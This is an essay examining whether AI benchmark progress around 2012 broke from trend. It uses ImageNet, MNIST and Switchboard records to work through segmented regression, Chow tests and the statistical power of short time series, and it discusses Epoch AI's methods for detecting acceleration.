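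The standard error of the kink date is the standard error of the gap divided by the size of the change in slope. For ImageNet it is about 0.46 years. Muggeo's package multiplies this by 1.96, the large-sample value, which gives a 95% interval from about two months after the 2010 contest to a few days before the 2012 one. But the fit estimates four parameters (a, b, S and T) from five points, which leaves one degree of freedom, so the multiplier should be 12.7. The interval then extends almost six years on either side of the estimated date, which is longer than the whole series.

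Muggeo's own example shows how much it helps to have more data points. He used figures for 30 age groups to estimate the age at which a mother's risk of having a baby with Down syndrome starts to rise. He put the kink at 31.1 years with a standard error of 0.7, so the confidence interval is less than three years wide.

Joined lines also need at least two points on each side of a break, and *Improved identification of breakpoints in piecewise regression and its applications* (2024) requires this in its fitting method. If the kink in the ImageNet record fell between the 2010 and 2011 contests, only the 2010 result would come before it. The first line could pass exactly through that result wherever the kink fell between the two contests, so every date in that year fits equally well, and almost as well as the best date overall.

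Longer records reduce these problems but don't remove them, as recent work on the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress became 90 percent faster in April 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis splits the same index at September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and finds a rate of 14 points a year for those models and 6 for others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, also from Epoch AI, adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break date implies.

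### The S-curve objection

Progress with a new technique often follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as the technique nears its limits. If deep learning did this, a bend fitted to the years just after 2012 would have reflected the steep middle of the curve rather than a lasting new rate. AI Impacts documents such a case in the height of the tallest building. The record grew slowly for thousands of years, then Egyptian pyramids raised it to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

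Five ImageNet results can't rule out an S-curve. Suppose a benchmark's error follows one from 30 percent down to a floor of 5 percent. In five successive years around the middle of the curve, the error could be 27.0, 23.3, 17.5, 11.7 and 8.0 percent, close to the ImageNet winners' 28.2, 25.8, 16.4, 11.7 and 6.7. Over the next two years it would fall only to 6.2 and then 5.4 percent, while a bend fitted to the first five numbers would have predicted much more progress.

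The objection has much less force if the error can fall all the way to zero. An ordinary S-curve, the logistic curve, then has the form

error = E / (1 + e^(k(t − m)))

where E is the starting error, m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Its logarithm is nearly flat well before m and falls by almost k every year well after it. So on the log scale, the S-curve is a bend with a rounded corner, and the new rate lasts. The rate slows again on this scale only if there is a floor above zero, for example because of wrong labels or words that even careful listeners hear differently.

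Switchboard allows a rough check, because people's own error rate is a natural candidate for the floor on machine error. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) had professional transcribers process the test recordings as part of their normal work. The transcribers made 5.9 percent errors, against 5.8 percent for Microsoft's system. IBM researchers disputed the comparison in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), concluding from their own transcription test that machines could match people on Switchboard but had not yet done so. By August 2017 Microsoft's error rate was 5.1 percent, below the candidate floor of 5.9 percent, and the yearly rate of improvement showed no sign of slowing. The record could still have flattened soon afterwards.

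The compute trend lasted longer. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016. From 2016 to 2022 it doubled every 5.9 months, or every 6.7 months counting 19 unusually large systems that they treat as a separate trend. Either way, the faster growth continued for about twelve years, too long to be a brief burst around AlexNet.

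## The case that progress was continuous

The ImageNet contest began in 2010, so its record leaves out most of the history of convolutional networks, the method that won in 2012. These networks had held records on smaller tasks since the 1990s, and in 2011 they beat people at recognising traffic signs. On the continuous reading, they improved gradually throughout, and the winning ImageNet error fell abruptly only because nobody entered a strong convolutional network until the third contest.

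### Neural-network records before AlexNet

The longest of these records is on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

| Date | Record-holding system | Error | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Three convolutional networks combined | 0.7% | 70 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network, trained on distorted copies of the digits | 0.40% | 40 |
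| 2006 | Convolutional network with a first round of training without labels | 0.39% | 39 |
| 2010 | Plain deep network on a graphics processor | 0.35% | 35 |
| March 2011 | Seven plain deep networks combined | 0.31% | 31 |
| Later in 2011 | Several convolutional networks combined | 0.27% | 27 |
| February 2012 | 35 convolutional networks combined | 0.23% | 23 |

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) traces the MNIST record from 2003 to March 2011, and *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) adds the last two results. All the systems in the table are neural networks, so MNIST has no step in 2012 where neural networks displaced another method. The newest ingredient was computing speed. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010)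 reports that plain networks without convolution, trained with the decades-old back-propagation algorithm, reached 0.35 percent error once they ran on graphics processors. The 2011 paper puts the speed-up at more than 50 times.

The same Swiss group, at the institute IDSIA, won a 2011 contest on photographs of German road signs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists the group's best January entries at 98.98 percent correct. These entries combined convolutional networks with networks that used hand-designed features. LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, describes the runner-up, another convolutional network, which scored 98.97 percent. Two separate teams had therefore reached almost the same accuracy 21 months before AlexNet's result. *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic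 sign classification*, by Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, reports that the IDSIA group scored 99.46 percent in the final using only learned features. People made about twice as many errors. Simple classifiers on hand-designed features, which the benchmark lists for comparison, scored between 92.3 and 95.7 percent.

These results show that deep learning was winning before AlexNet, but some of them also look like jumps. In February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues cut the error on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, from 18.50 to 11.21 percent. That 39 percent cut was slightly larger than AlexNet's 36 percent cut on ImageNet. They also cut the error on handwritten Chinese characters by 35 percent.

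Their CIFAR-10 experiments split the gain into stages. The error was 28 percent with unaltered training images and 20 percent with randomly shifted ones. Scaling and rotating the images as well as shifting them took off another 3 points, and averaging the predictions of eight networks brought the error to 11.21 percent. But the first two results were worse than the existing record of 18.50 percent, so publishing each stage separately would have added only one step to the record, at about 17 percent. The final step to 11.21 percent would still have cut the error by a third.

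The MNIST record did not improve steadily either. The number of misread digits fell by 30 in the five years after 1998, by 5 in the next seven years, and by 12 in the two years after that. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.02 a year from 2003 to 2010 and by about 0.22 a year from 2010 to 2012. If anything, this suggests a bend around 2010, when the group started using graphics processors. But these changes are small. A count of 35 errors would typically change by about six on a different sample of 10,000 digits, and people misread about 20 digits in a sample that size. MNIST is better evidence that neural networks were already good before 2012 than that they improved smoothly.

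### Steady progress in other algorithms

If algorithms usually improve gradually, the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims a break. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) gathered performance records and concluded that improvements "tend to be incremental, forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years."

| Domain | Average progress | Steadiness |
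|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula) | Best solving times fell 19% a year from 2007 to 2011 on industrial and handcrafted problems | 13% a year at first, then 36% |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess over four decades, and one handicap stone a year in Go over three | Fairly steady, apart from a chess jump in 2008 |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year since the 1970s | Fairly steady, but later records used far more computing time |
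| Physics simulations | Better algorithms helped about as much as better hardware | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers) | Speed roughly doubled each year | Some software versions gained over five times as much as others |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Some vision tasks had recently sped up |

Chess has one of the longest records here, forty years of mostly smooth progress with one large jump, in 2008, that looks real. The 2017 blog survey attributed the jump to hardware, but Grace compared three rating lists and found a more mixed cause. One list had switched to faster computers just as a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The other two also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, although their hardware had not changed, so at least part of the jump came from software.

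Progress on individual problems was also much less even than the averages suggest. Grace compared the best times on 189 satisfiability problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. Some took almost as long two years later, others took almost no time, and the rest were spread evenly in between. One problem in an older set took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.21 seconds in 1996. The overall rate looks steadier because it averages over many problems. A single benchmark such as ImageNet may behave more like one of those problems than like the average.

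Grace called the report "a collection of first glances" and fitted no models with breaks. Most of its domains did not switch to deep learning in the years it covers, so they show how often algorithms improve in jumps generally, but little about 2012. The report also favours areas where progress is easy to measure. AI Impacts later noted that its findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning seemed to have moved faster since then.

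The report includes a 2013 email about AlexNet from Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the 1980s and 1990s. He called the method "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and credited a very efficient implementation on graphics processors and eight months of trying things out. That supports continuity of method, but an old method can still produce a sudden change in scores when someone runs it at the right scale. LeCun also called the result a "smashing victory" and said it had stunned the whole computer vision community.

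### Why researchers' incentives smooth the record

A benchmark record can also rise smoothly when the ideas behind it arrive in large steps. In the short blog post *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt argues that researchers work on a new method until it beats the best published score, then stop and publish. Any further gain the method could have given appears later, in other people's papers, so a large idea enters the record as a series of small improvements.

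Greenblatt's main example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers and makes training much easier. He thinks removing it would badly damage current models, but the paper that introduced it lowered the best top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent. He also attributes part of the smoothness of progress to growing computing power. He allows for exceptions when a method can easily beat the record by a wide margin, and he thinks ResNet, a design with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, was one.

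Commenters on the post raised several objections. One argued that ImageNet had stopped being a good measure because most progress was now happening elsewhere, so small gains near its ceiling were weak evidence about the pace of the field. Another objected that adding more points to a curve does not rule out a jump between two of them. A third argued that the first few innovations in a technology are usually more abrupt than later ones. For example, the first aeroplane to fly more than a few kilometres was a sudden change, whereas airliners now improve modestly from year to year.

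The last objection is the most serious one for 2012. Greenblatt drew his evidence from the later years of ImageNet, when hundreds of researchers were refining the same kind of network, but few people were using that kind of network when AlexNet appeared. Contest entrants also have less reason to stop early, because they don't know what score their rivals will submit. The AlexNet team beat the previous winner by 9.4 points, far more than it needed to.

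Greenblatt also meant the argument as a warning against expecting AI progress to stay smooth when incentives change. If researchers do smooth the record, that would explain why we might see no break, but it would also make the lack of a break weaker evidence that the underlying progress was smooth.

### How S-curves can add up to a smooth line

A single technique often gives diminishing returns. In an email that Grace reproduces, the computer scientist Ernest Davis describes the usual pattern in language processing. An almost trivial method does fairly well at first. For example, matching each pronoun to the most recent noun it could refer to is right about 75 or 80 percent of the time. Some easy improvements follow, and then large amounts of data and effort bring smaller and smaller gains.

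The combined record of several techniques can keep rising steadily if each new one takes off before the last has run out. Suppose every new method follows a logistic S-curve, takes four years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its full effect, and eventually cuts the logarithm of the error by the same amount. If these gains add up, the pace of the combined record depends on how often new methods arrive.

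| Interval between new methods | Slowest pace, relative to average | Fastest pace, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 4 years | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| 8 years | 0.21 | 2.20 |

If new methods arrive every two years, their separate curves blend together in the record, but if they arrive every eight years, progress alternates between near-standstill and bursts, as it did on MNIST between 2003 and 2012. Progress would accelerate smoothly only if each new method gave a somewhat larger gain than the last, or if the intervals between methods gradually shrank. A method with a much larger gain than those before and after it would still leave a visible step.

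The calculation assumes that gains add up, which holds for improvements to existing networks, such as batch normalisation. But deep learning largely replaced hand-designed features. When one method replaces another, the record follows whichever is best at the time, so a new method can improve for years before it affects the record. On CIFAR-10 in 2011, for example, the IDSIA group's convolutional network had 19.51 percent error, just behind the record of 18.50 percent. When the new method overtakes the old one, the record starts to improve at the new method's faster rate, so it bends even if both methods improved smoothly.

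### How sharp a smooth curve can be

A model of smooth acceleration can also turn into a kink if we let it curve tightly enough. One way to write a gradual change of rate is

log error = a − r·t − (Δ/k)·ln(1 + e^(k(t − T)))

where r is the old yearly rate of improvement, Δ is the increase in that rate, T is the midpoint of the change and k sets how quickly it happens. Most of the change, from 10 to 90 percent of Δ, takes about 4.4/k years. As k grows, the curve approaches two straight lines that meet at T. The gap between the curve and those lines is widest at T, where it equals Δ·ln 2/k.

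The joined-line fit for ImageNet gave a change of rate of 0.36 a year. Assuming an error of about 25.8 percent at the midpoint, spreading that change over one year would put the smooth curve only 1.4 points below the kinked line. The gap would be 2.8 points for a two-year change and 5.2 points for a four-year change. A straight line through the five winning errors misses the 2011 result by 2.3 points, more than the one-year gap, so yearly results couldn't be used to distinguish a one-year change from a kink. A four-year change would be meaningfully different from a kink, and five yearly results can't rule it out. Even a quadratic fitted to the log error comes within about 8 percent of every winner's result.

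A gentle curve is harder to fit to longer records. The growth rate of training compute changed around 2010, and a smooth curve that matched the growth on both sides would have to make most of its turn within a few years. Calling that curve continuous is defensible, but its forecasts would be almost the same as those from a sharp bend.

The S-curve account has a different problem, which is that it can fit any record if we can add a new curve wherever progress speeds up. It is testable only if we work out the individual curves without looking at the record. Grace suggests doing this by running old algorithms on modern hardware. For ImageNet, that would mean training the best convolutional networks of 2009, 2010 and 2011 on the 2012 contest's photographs. If progress was continuous, their error rates should fall year by year from around the 26 percent of conventional methods towards AlexNet's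 16.4 percent. If all three stayed near 26 percent, something important changed with AlexNet itself. If the 2009 network already came close to 16 percent, the algorithms had hardly changed, and the fall in 2012 came from the computing power to run them.

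## The case that the records are too short to tell

A jump, a bend and a gentle curve can each be drawn close to the five winning ImageNet results. A sceptic would say that we should expect this from five noisy points whatever happened in 2012, and that it is a mistake to choose among them. We can use the typical scatter of yearly results around a trend to calculate how large a break must be before a test is likely to detect it. For a record as short as ImageNet's, the break would have to be far larger than any that people have proposed.

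### How large a break must be

Suppose a benchmark has one result a year, and each result misses the true trend line by a random amount with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. Suppose also that we know the break date in advance. The full segmented-regression equation then amounts to two separate lines, and the precision of its estimates depends only on σ and the number of years on each side. With five years before the break and five after, the calculation goes like this:

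1. The variance of a fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their average. Five consecutive years lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 years from their middle. The squares add up to 10, so the variance is σ²/10.
2. S, the change in slope, is the difference between two such slopes, so their variances add. The total is 0.2σ², and the standard error is its square root, about 0.45σ per year.
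3. L, the jump, is the gap between the two lines at the break. The variance of a line at any date is σ²/n, where n is its number of points, plus the slope's variance times the squared distance from the middle of the line. We have to extend the old line to three years past its middle, which gives σ²(1/5 + 9/10), or 1.1σ². The new line starts two years before its middle, which gives σ²(1/5 + 4/10), or 0.6σ².
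4. The total for L is 1.7σ², so its standard error is about 1.3σ.

The ImageNet record has two years before the break and three after, so the slopes have variances of 2σ² and 0.5σ². The standard error rises to about 1.6σ per year for S and about 2.4σ for L.

A test will usually detect a break only if it is several standard errors in size. If we knew σ, a break of 2.8 standard errors would give 80 percent power at p < 0.05. It takes 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 so that noise pulls the estimate below it only one time in five. In practice we have to estimate σ from the residuals, and the required size rises as the residual degrees of freedom fall. It is 3.4 standard errors with six degrees of freedom and about 16 with one.

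| Years before + after | Standard error of S, per year | Standard error of L | Smallest bend detectable with 80% power, per year | Smallest jump detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 1.6σ | 2.4σ | 26σ | 39σ |
| 3 + 3 | 1.0σ | 1.8σ | 5.7σ | 10σ |
| 5 + 5 | 0.45σ | 1.3σ | 1.5σ | 4.4σ |
| 10 + 10 | 0.16σ | 0.90σ | 0.46σ | 2.7σ |
| 20 + 20 | 0.055σ | 0.63σ | 0.16σ | 1.8σ |

Doubling the number of years on each side of 2012 divides the standard error of the bend by nearly three, but that of the jump by only about 1.4. Longer records therefore help most in testing whether the rate of progress changed.

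To apply the table to ImageNet, we need a value for σ. We can estimate it only from how far the last three winners depart from a straight line on the logarithmic scale, because the first two fit their line exactly. The estimate is 0.09, which means a typical winner's error rate is about 9 percent off the trend. But with only one degree of freedom, this estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 2.9, or from a miss of 4 percent to a miss by a factor of about seventeen.

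If σ is 0.09, the smallest bend we could detect from the five winners with 80 percent power is about 2.3 a year in log error. The factor by which the winning error shrank each year would have had to become about ten times larger. We estimate a bend of 0.36 a year, and a true bend of that size would reach p < 0.05 in only about 16 percent of such records. Detecting it with 80 percent power would require a σ of about 0.014, with every winner within a percent or two of its trend line.

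Low power also weakens the case for smooth progress. If a test would miss a real bend five times out of six, a non-significant result is little evidence that the rate stayed the same. Low power makes significant results less trustworthy too, because the estimate of a small bend must be exaggerated to reach the threshold. In a record with five years on each side and a known σ, an estimated bend must exceed 0.88σ a year to be significant. A real bend of 0.4σ a year would reach that threshold only if noise more than doubled the estimate.

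Later contests would have given a much better estimate of σ, but the old trend would still rest on two winners. The standard error of the bend could therefore never fall below 1.4σ a year, however many results came afterwards. With σ at 0.09 and many later winners on a straight line, the smallest detectable bend would be about 0.36 a year, almost exactly the size of the one we estimate.

We can also gain statistical power by assuming that there was no jump in 2012, only a possible change in slope. The smallest bend we can detect in the five-point record then drops from 26σ to about 7σ a year. But if there was a jump, we would mistake it for part of the bend.

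The sceptic's argument applies only to claims about the trend. It does not affect AlexNet's lead over the 2012 runner-up, which was measured in a single contest and does not depend on σ.

### How noise makes a jump look like a bend

The estimates of L and S come from the same few results, so a single unusual result changes both and can create a false jump and a false bend. If the 2011 winner's error was one percentage point above the true trend because a stronger team didn't enter, the line through the 2010 and 2011 results would be one point a year too flat, and its forecast for 2012 would be two points too high. AlexNet's jump would then look two points larger than it was, and the increase in the rate of improvement after 2012 would look one point a year larger than it was.

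If luck put AlexNet's 2012 error one point below the new trend, the line fitted to the last three results would start 0.83 points too low and fall half a point a year too slowly. The jump would look bigger and the bend smaller, so part of a real bend would look like a jump.

Errors in the old line generally push the estimates of the jump and the bend in the same direction, while errors in the new line push them in opposite directions. With five years on each side, these effects nearly cancel, and the estimates have a correlation of only about 0.17. With two years before and three after, the old line is so uncertain that its errors dominate, and the correlation is about 0.65. The ImageNet jump and bend are therefore not two separate findings, since both depend heavily on whether progress between 2010 and 2011 was really as slow as it looked.

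### What simulations of short series show

The figures above assume independent noise. Researchers who evaluate health policies have tested more realistic cases by generating thousands of artificial series with a known break and counting how often their methods detect it. Linden (2025) did this in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* for series of 10 to 100 points with varying degrees of **autocorrelation**, the tendency of each deviation from the trend to resemble the one before. With 20 points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, an 80 percent chance of detection required a jump of about three times the noise or a slope change of about half the noise per period. With 50 points, the required jump fell only to 2.5 times the noise, while the required slope change fell to 0.15 times the noise per period.

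Jumps were easier to detect than bends in series shorter than about 20 data points, and bends were easier to detect in longer ones. This could bias the debate about 2012, because researchers who test many short records and report only the significant results will tend to report jumps, even if bends are just as common.

Linden found that series of 10 points gave unreliable results. Effects had to be up to four times as large as in series of 20 points to be detected, and autocorrelation had nearly the opposite influence from the one it had at every other length. He advises caution with fewer than 20 points. Other researchers' rules of thumb are looser, but the ImageNet record is too short even for the most lenient one he cites. That rule, from a group within the Cochrane collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, requires at least three points on each side of the break, and ImageNet has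 two before 2012.

Autocorrelation can make a run of good years look like a new trend. Benchmark records probably have a good deal of it, since later entrants can reuse a strong method. In Linden's figures for 30 points, the slope change needed for 80 percent power was about three times as large at an autocorrelation of 0.9 as at −0.9.

Statistical corrections for autocorrelation need long series. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated the equation we used for ImageNet, with 6 to 100 points and autocorrelation from 0 to 0.8. On average, every method they tried estimated the jump and the bend correctly. But every method also underestimated the autocorrelation, which made the standard errors too small, so an analyst would report breaks with too much confidence. For series with fewer than 12 points,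 they preferred ordinary regression, which ignores autocorrelation. The usual test for autocorrelation also performed poorly unless the series was long and the autocorrelation strong, so we can't use it to check whether ImageNet's noise is independent.

Turner and colleagues reanalysed 190 published series to see how large real effects tend to be. The median jump was 1.5 times the noise, and the median slope change was 0.13 times the noise per period. Even if the noise is independent and the date of the break is known, reaching 80 percent power takes about 58 points for the median jump and about 46 for the median slope change. The median series in their collection had 48 points, which a benchmark with one result a year would take about 48 years to accumulate.

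A break is harder to detect when its date is unknown. In *Testing for changes in polynomial regression* (2008), Aue, Horváth and colleagues tested for a break at an unknown date in series that climbed steadily, then dropped to zero and stayed there. When the break was in the middle, the drop was 1.5 times the noise, and their test detected it in 34 percent of series with 50 points, 72 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 200. When the break came a fifth of the way through, the test detected it in 29, 57 and 91 percent. They remark that many of these changes are hard to see by eye. One series of 200 points with an early break looks like a single line sloping downwards.

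### Whether more results per year would help

Some researchers think that the usual rules require too many time points. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, the paper on school closures, concludes that a few are enough if each one averages many measurements. In its simulations, pupils took between 6 and 20 tests, with a change halfway through. Eight tests were enough to detect a sudden loss equal to 30 percent of a year's learning with 80 percent power if about 500 pupils took each one. By this argument, we could make up for the small number of ImageNet contests by using every entry in each contest instead of just the winner.

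The argument depends on where the noise comes from. In the simulations, each pupil's score varied independently, so averaging over 500 pupils removed nearly all the noise. No test was harder than expected for everyone, and no year was unusually bad for the whole country. If there are such shared shocks, the noise in a yearly average is

σ² = σ²(year) + σ²(entry) / m

where m is the number of entries. More entries reduce only the last term. Suppose that individual entries vary by 0.2 in log error and that a whole contest year varies by 0.09. The noise is then 0.22 with one entry, 0.11 with ten and 0.092 with a hundred. After that, nothing but more years will help.

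Several shared shocks could have shifted many ImageNet scores at once. The organisers changed the categories in 2011 and 2012. All five of AlexNet's rivals in 2012 used Fisher vectors, so any advance or dead end in that method would have shifted all their scores together. Using every entry also changes the question from how good the best system was to how good the typical one was. Adding test photographs would barely help, because the sampling error in AlexNet's score was already tiny.

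The school data show that testing many pupils does little to make up for having few test dates. The paper followed one group of more than 40,000 Dutch pupils, with only three tests after the first closure. The basic model estimated that their rate of learning changed by −7.3 points on the test's scale. Adding a squared time term, to allow for children learning more slowly as they get older, changed the estimate to +24.8. Having so many pupils kept the standard errors to 0.13 and 0.28, but three dates could not show which model was right. The same ambiguity affects the ImageNet record, where a curved trend and a bend are both plausible.

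### Whether pooling benchmarks would help

Combining several benchmarks is another way to gain statistical power. Medical researchers combine separate studies with meta-analysis, which averages their estimates and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series* (Korevaar, Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main versions. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every series has the same true jump or bend, so the estimates differ only through noise. A random-effects analysis lets the true size vary between series and estimates its average.

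If the effect is fixed, meaning that the bend is the same in every benchmark, pooling can help a lot. Suppose we had ten benchmarks like ImageNet, each with two results before 2012 and three after, and all with the same σ. The standard error of the bend would fall from 1.6σ to 0.5σ a year, and we would have ten residual degrees of freedom instead of one. The smallest detectable bend would be about 1.6σ a year, almost as small as for a single record with five years on each side.

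This calculation assumes that the noise in different benchmarks is independent. That is doubtful for deep learning, because the same laboratories, graphics processors and training tricks contributed to progress in both speech and images. If the noise in any two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, pooling ten of them would cut the standard error only to about 1.2σ a year, and no number of benchmarks could bring it below 1.1σ. A lucky year shared by every benchmark would also look exactly like a break common to all of them.

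Pooling benchmarks around a single date also requires them to break at the same time, and the ones in this debate did not. Speech recognition improved suddenly in 2011, ImageNet results in 2012, and object detection more than a year after that. Pooling them would blur the breaks, and averaging the records would make progress look like smooth acceleration.

The size of the break may also differ between benchmarks. The yearly fall in log error increased by about 0.36 on ImageNet and 0.20 on MNIST. A random-effects analysis allows for such differences, but it estimates the average bend across benchmarks and doesn't show whether a particular record had one. It also needs a good estimate of how much the true bends vary, and Korevaar and colleagues found that analyses often overestimated this variation when the series were short. Pooling jumps and bends in separate analyses, as is common, loses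 further information because it ignores the correlation between the two estimates within each series.

Cruz, Gillen and colleagues (2018) tested pooling in *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model*. They wanted to know whether a new nursing system had improved patient satisfaction in five hospital units, using five years of monthly scores. Their model assumes that the units share one break date but lets each have its own jump and bend. In simulations with one, three or five series of 60 or 120 points, adding series increased the power to detect a change in slope and made estimates of the break date more accurate.

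Pooling more series raised the false positive rate when the series were short and autocorrelated. With 60 points and an autocorrelation of 0.6, the rate rose from 4.6 percent with one series to 7.0 percent with three and 10.0 percent with five, twice the intended 5 percent. With 120 points it stayed below 5 percent throughout. Cruz and colleagues recommend at least 120 points when autocorrelation is high. A significant result in their test means only that at least one series changed, so if ImageNet were one of five pooled benchmarks, the break could be in one of the other four.

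### False alarms with hundreds of models

Pooling is most likely to work on modern AI records, because researchers release dozens of models a year and test them on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts models on one scale of capability, even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks. It also tests how quickly this scale would reveal a sudden acceleration, using artificial data in which the right answer is known.

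In the example settings, 600 simulated models appear over ten years, and each is tested on a quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. Capability grows at a steady rate until a chosen date, then faster. The noise is equivalent to a little under two months of progress. The researchers estimate the capability scores from the benchmark results alone, then fit two lines to the frontier models' scores and estimate the date of the break as part of the fit. They count the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

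The method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long on average at four times the baseline noise level as at half the baseline. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up took nearly as long to detect as a twofold one.

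The researchers then ran the method on data with no acceleration. It falsely reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Part of the reason is probably that the detection rule compares the ratio of the slopes with a threshold without accounting for their uncertainty. A slope fitted to a few months of new models can easily be twice the old one by chance. Searching for the date of the acceleration also makes false detections more likely.

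Given these figures, an alarm is limited evidence of an acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when there was one as when there wasn't. In that case, an alarm would raise a prior probability of 50 percent to about 72 percent, and one of 20 percent to about 40 percent. Epoch AI describes the method as fairly ad hoc and treats it as a monitoring tool that can flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

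On real data since 2023, the method put a break in April 2024, the same month that Epoch AI reports for its Capabilities Index. The acceleration was 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold, and fell to about 1.7-fold when the sparser results from 2019 to 2022 were added. The researchers note that a separate measure, the length of task that AI systems can complete, also sped up in 2024, by a factor of about 1.75. This is useful support, but the two measures cover many of the same models, so they could share the same noise.

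This method is hard to apply to 2012. It assumes that a single number can summarise what a system can do. That assumption holds fairly well for today's language models, although some do better on coding than the number predicts and others on images. The method also needs many models that have each been tested on several benchmarks, and Epoch AI dropped those with results on three or fewer. Even its data for 2019 to 2022 covered only a handful of models. A trained system of AlexNet's time usually did one job. AlexNet could not be tested on Switchboard and a speech recogniser could not label photographs, so there were no shared results to put the two records on one scale.

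## Choosing the scale on which progress is measured

We have to choose a scale before we can fit a line to even a single record. For the ImageNet winners, that choice determines whether a formal test detects a break in 2012. The Chow test, which compares the fit of one line with that of two separate lines, gives p = 0.04 on the raw error rates and p = 0.37 on their logarithms.

### The Chow test on raw and log error

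We treat the five contests as one year apart and put the break at 2012, fitting one line to 2010 and 2011 and another to 2012 through 2014. This leaves one residual degree of freedom on either scale.

| Step | Raw error (points) | Natural log of error |
|---|---|---|
| RSS₀, one line through all five results | 8.491 | 0.0598 |
| RSS₁, line through 2010–2011 | 0 | 0 |
| RSS₂, line through 2012–2014 | 0.015 | 0.00805 |
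| Top of the fraction, (RSS₀ − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2 | 4.238 | 0.0259 |
| Bottom of the fraction, (RSS₁ + RSS₂) / 1 | 0.015 | 0.00805 |
| F | 282 | 3.2 |
| p | 0.04 | 0.37 |

With 2 and 1 degrees of freedom, p is simply 1/√(1 + 2F), so anyone can check the last row by hand.

F is very large on the raw scale because the last three winners happen to lie within 0.1 point of a straight line, which makes the denominator of F tiny. The test finds a break on the raw scale even though a single line fits better there than on the log scale, accounting for 97.5 percent of the variation in raw error and 95.7 percent of the variation in log error.

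The result on raw error is also fragile. If the 2013 winner's error had been 12.2 percent instead of 11.7, F would be 14 and p would be 0.18. Using two decimal places for the last three errors (16.42, 11.74 and 6.66) cuts F to 157 and raises p to 0.056, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. Using the actual release dates instead of even yearly spacing cuts F to 7.6 and raises p to 0.25. On log error, p is at least 0.37 under all three changes.

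### When a jump and a bend fit equally well

Scale also affects which kind of break we can claim. On log error, the line through the first two winners and the line fitted to the last three cross about a month after the 2011 contest, where Muggeo's method put the kink. A single joined bend at that date therefore gives the same fitted values at all five contests as a jump plus a bend in 2012, with a residual sum of squares of 0.00805. Both models have four parameters, but the first estimates the break date T and the second estimates the jump L. Because the fits and the parameter counts are the same, no test on these five numbers can separate the two models.

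The size of the jump then depends on when we date it. Just after the 2011 contest, the new line is 3 percent above the old one. It is 14 percent below halfway to the next contest and 28 percent below at the 2012 contest. A contest in the spring of 2012 would have helped distinguish a jump from a bend, because the old trend predicts a winning error of 24.7 percent for that date and the joined bend predicts 21.3 percent.

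On raw error, the two lines would meet about ten months before the 2010 contest, nowhere near 2012. The second line is already 4.5 points below the first at the 2011 contest and 7.0 points below it at the 2012 contest, so two separate lines need a drop between them. The best fit with two joined lines has a residual sum of squares of 6.1, about 400 times that of the separate lines, and it misses AlexNet's error by nearly 2 points. Whether 2 points is a large miss depends on how much winners normally scatter around their trend, and the last three winners' scatter of only 0.1 points is probably luck.

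### How many years of progress AlexNet was worth

AI Impacts put AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of trend, depending on the scale. The table gives those figures to one decimal place, adds two other common scales and lists them all alongside the Chow test.

| Scale | AlexNet's lead, in years of 2010–2011 progress | F for a break at 2012 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.9 | 282 | 0.04 |
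| Square root of error | 3.5 | 8.8 | 0.23 |
| Logit, ln(error / (1 − error)) | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Log error | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| Reciprocal of error | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.47 |

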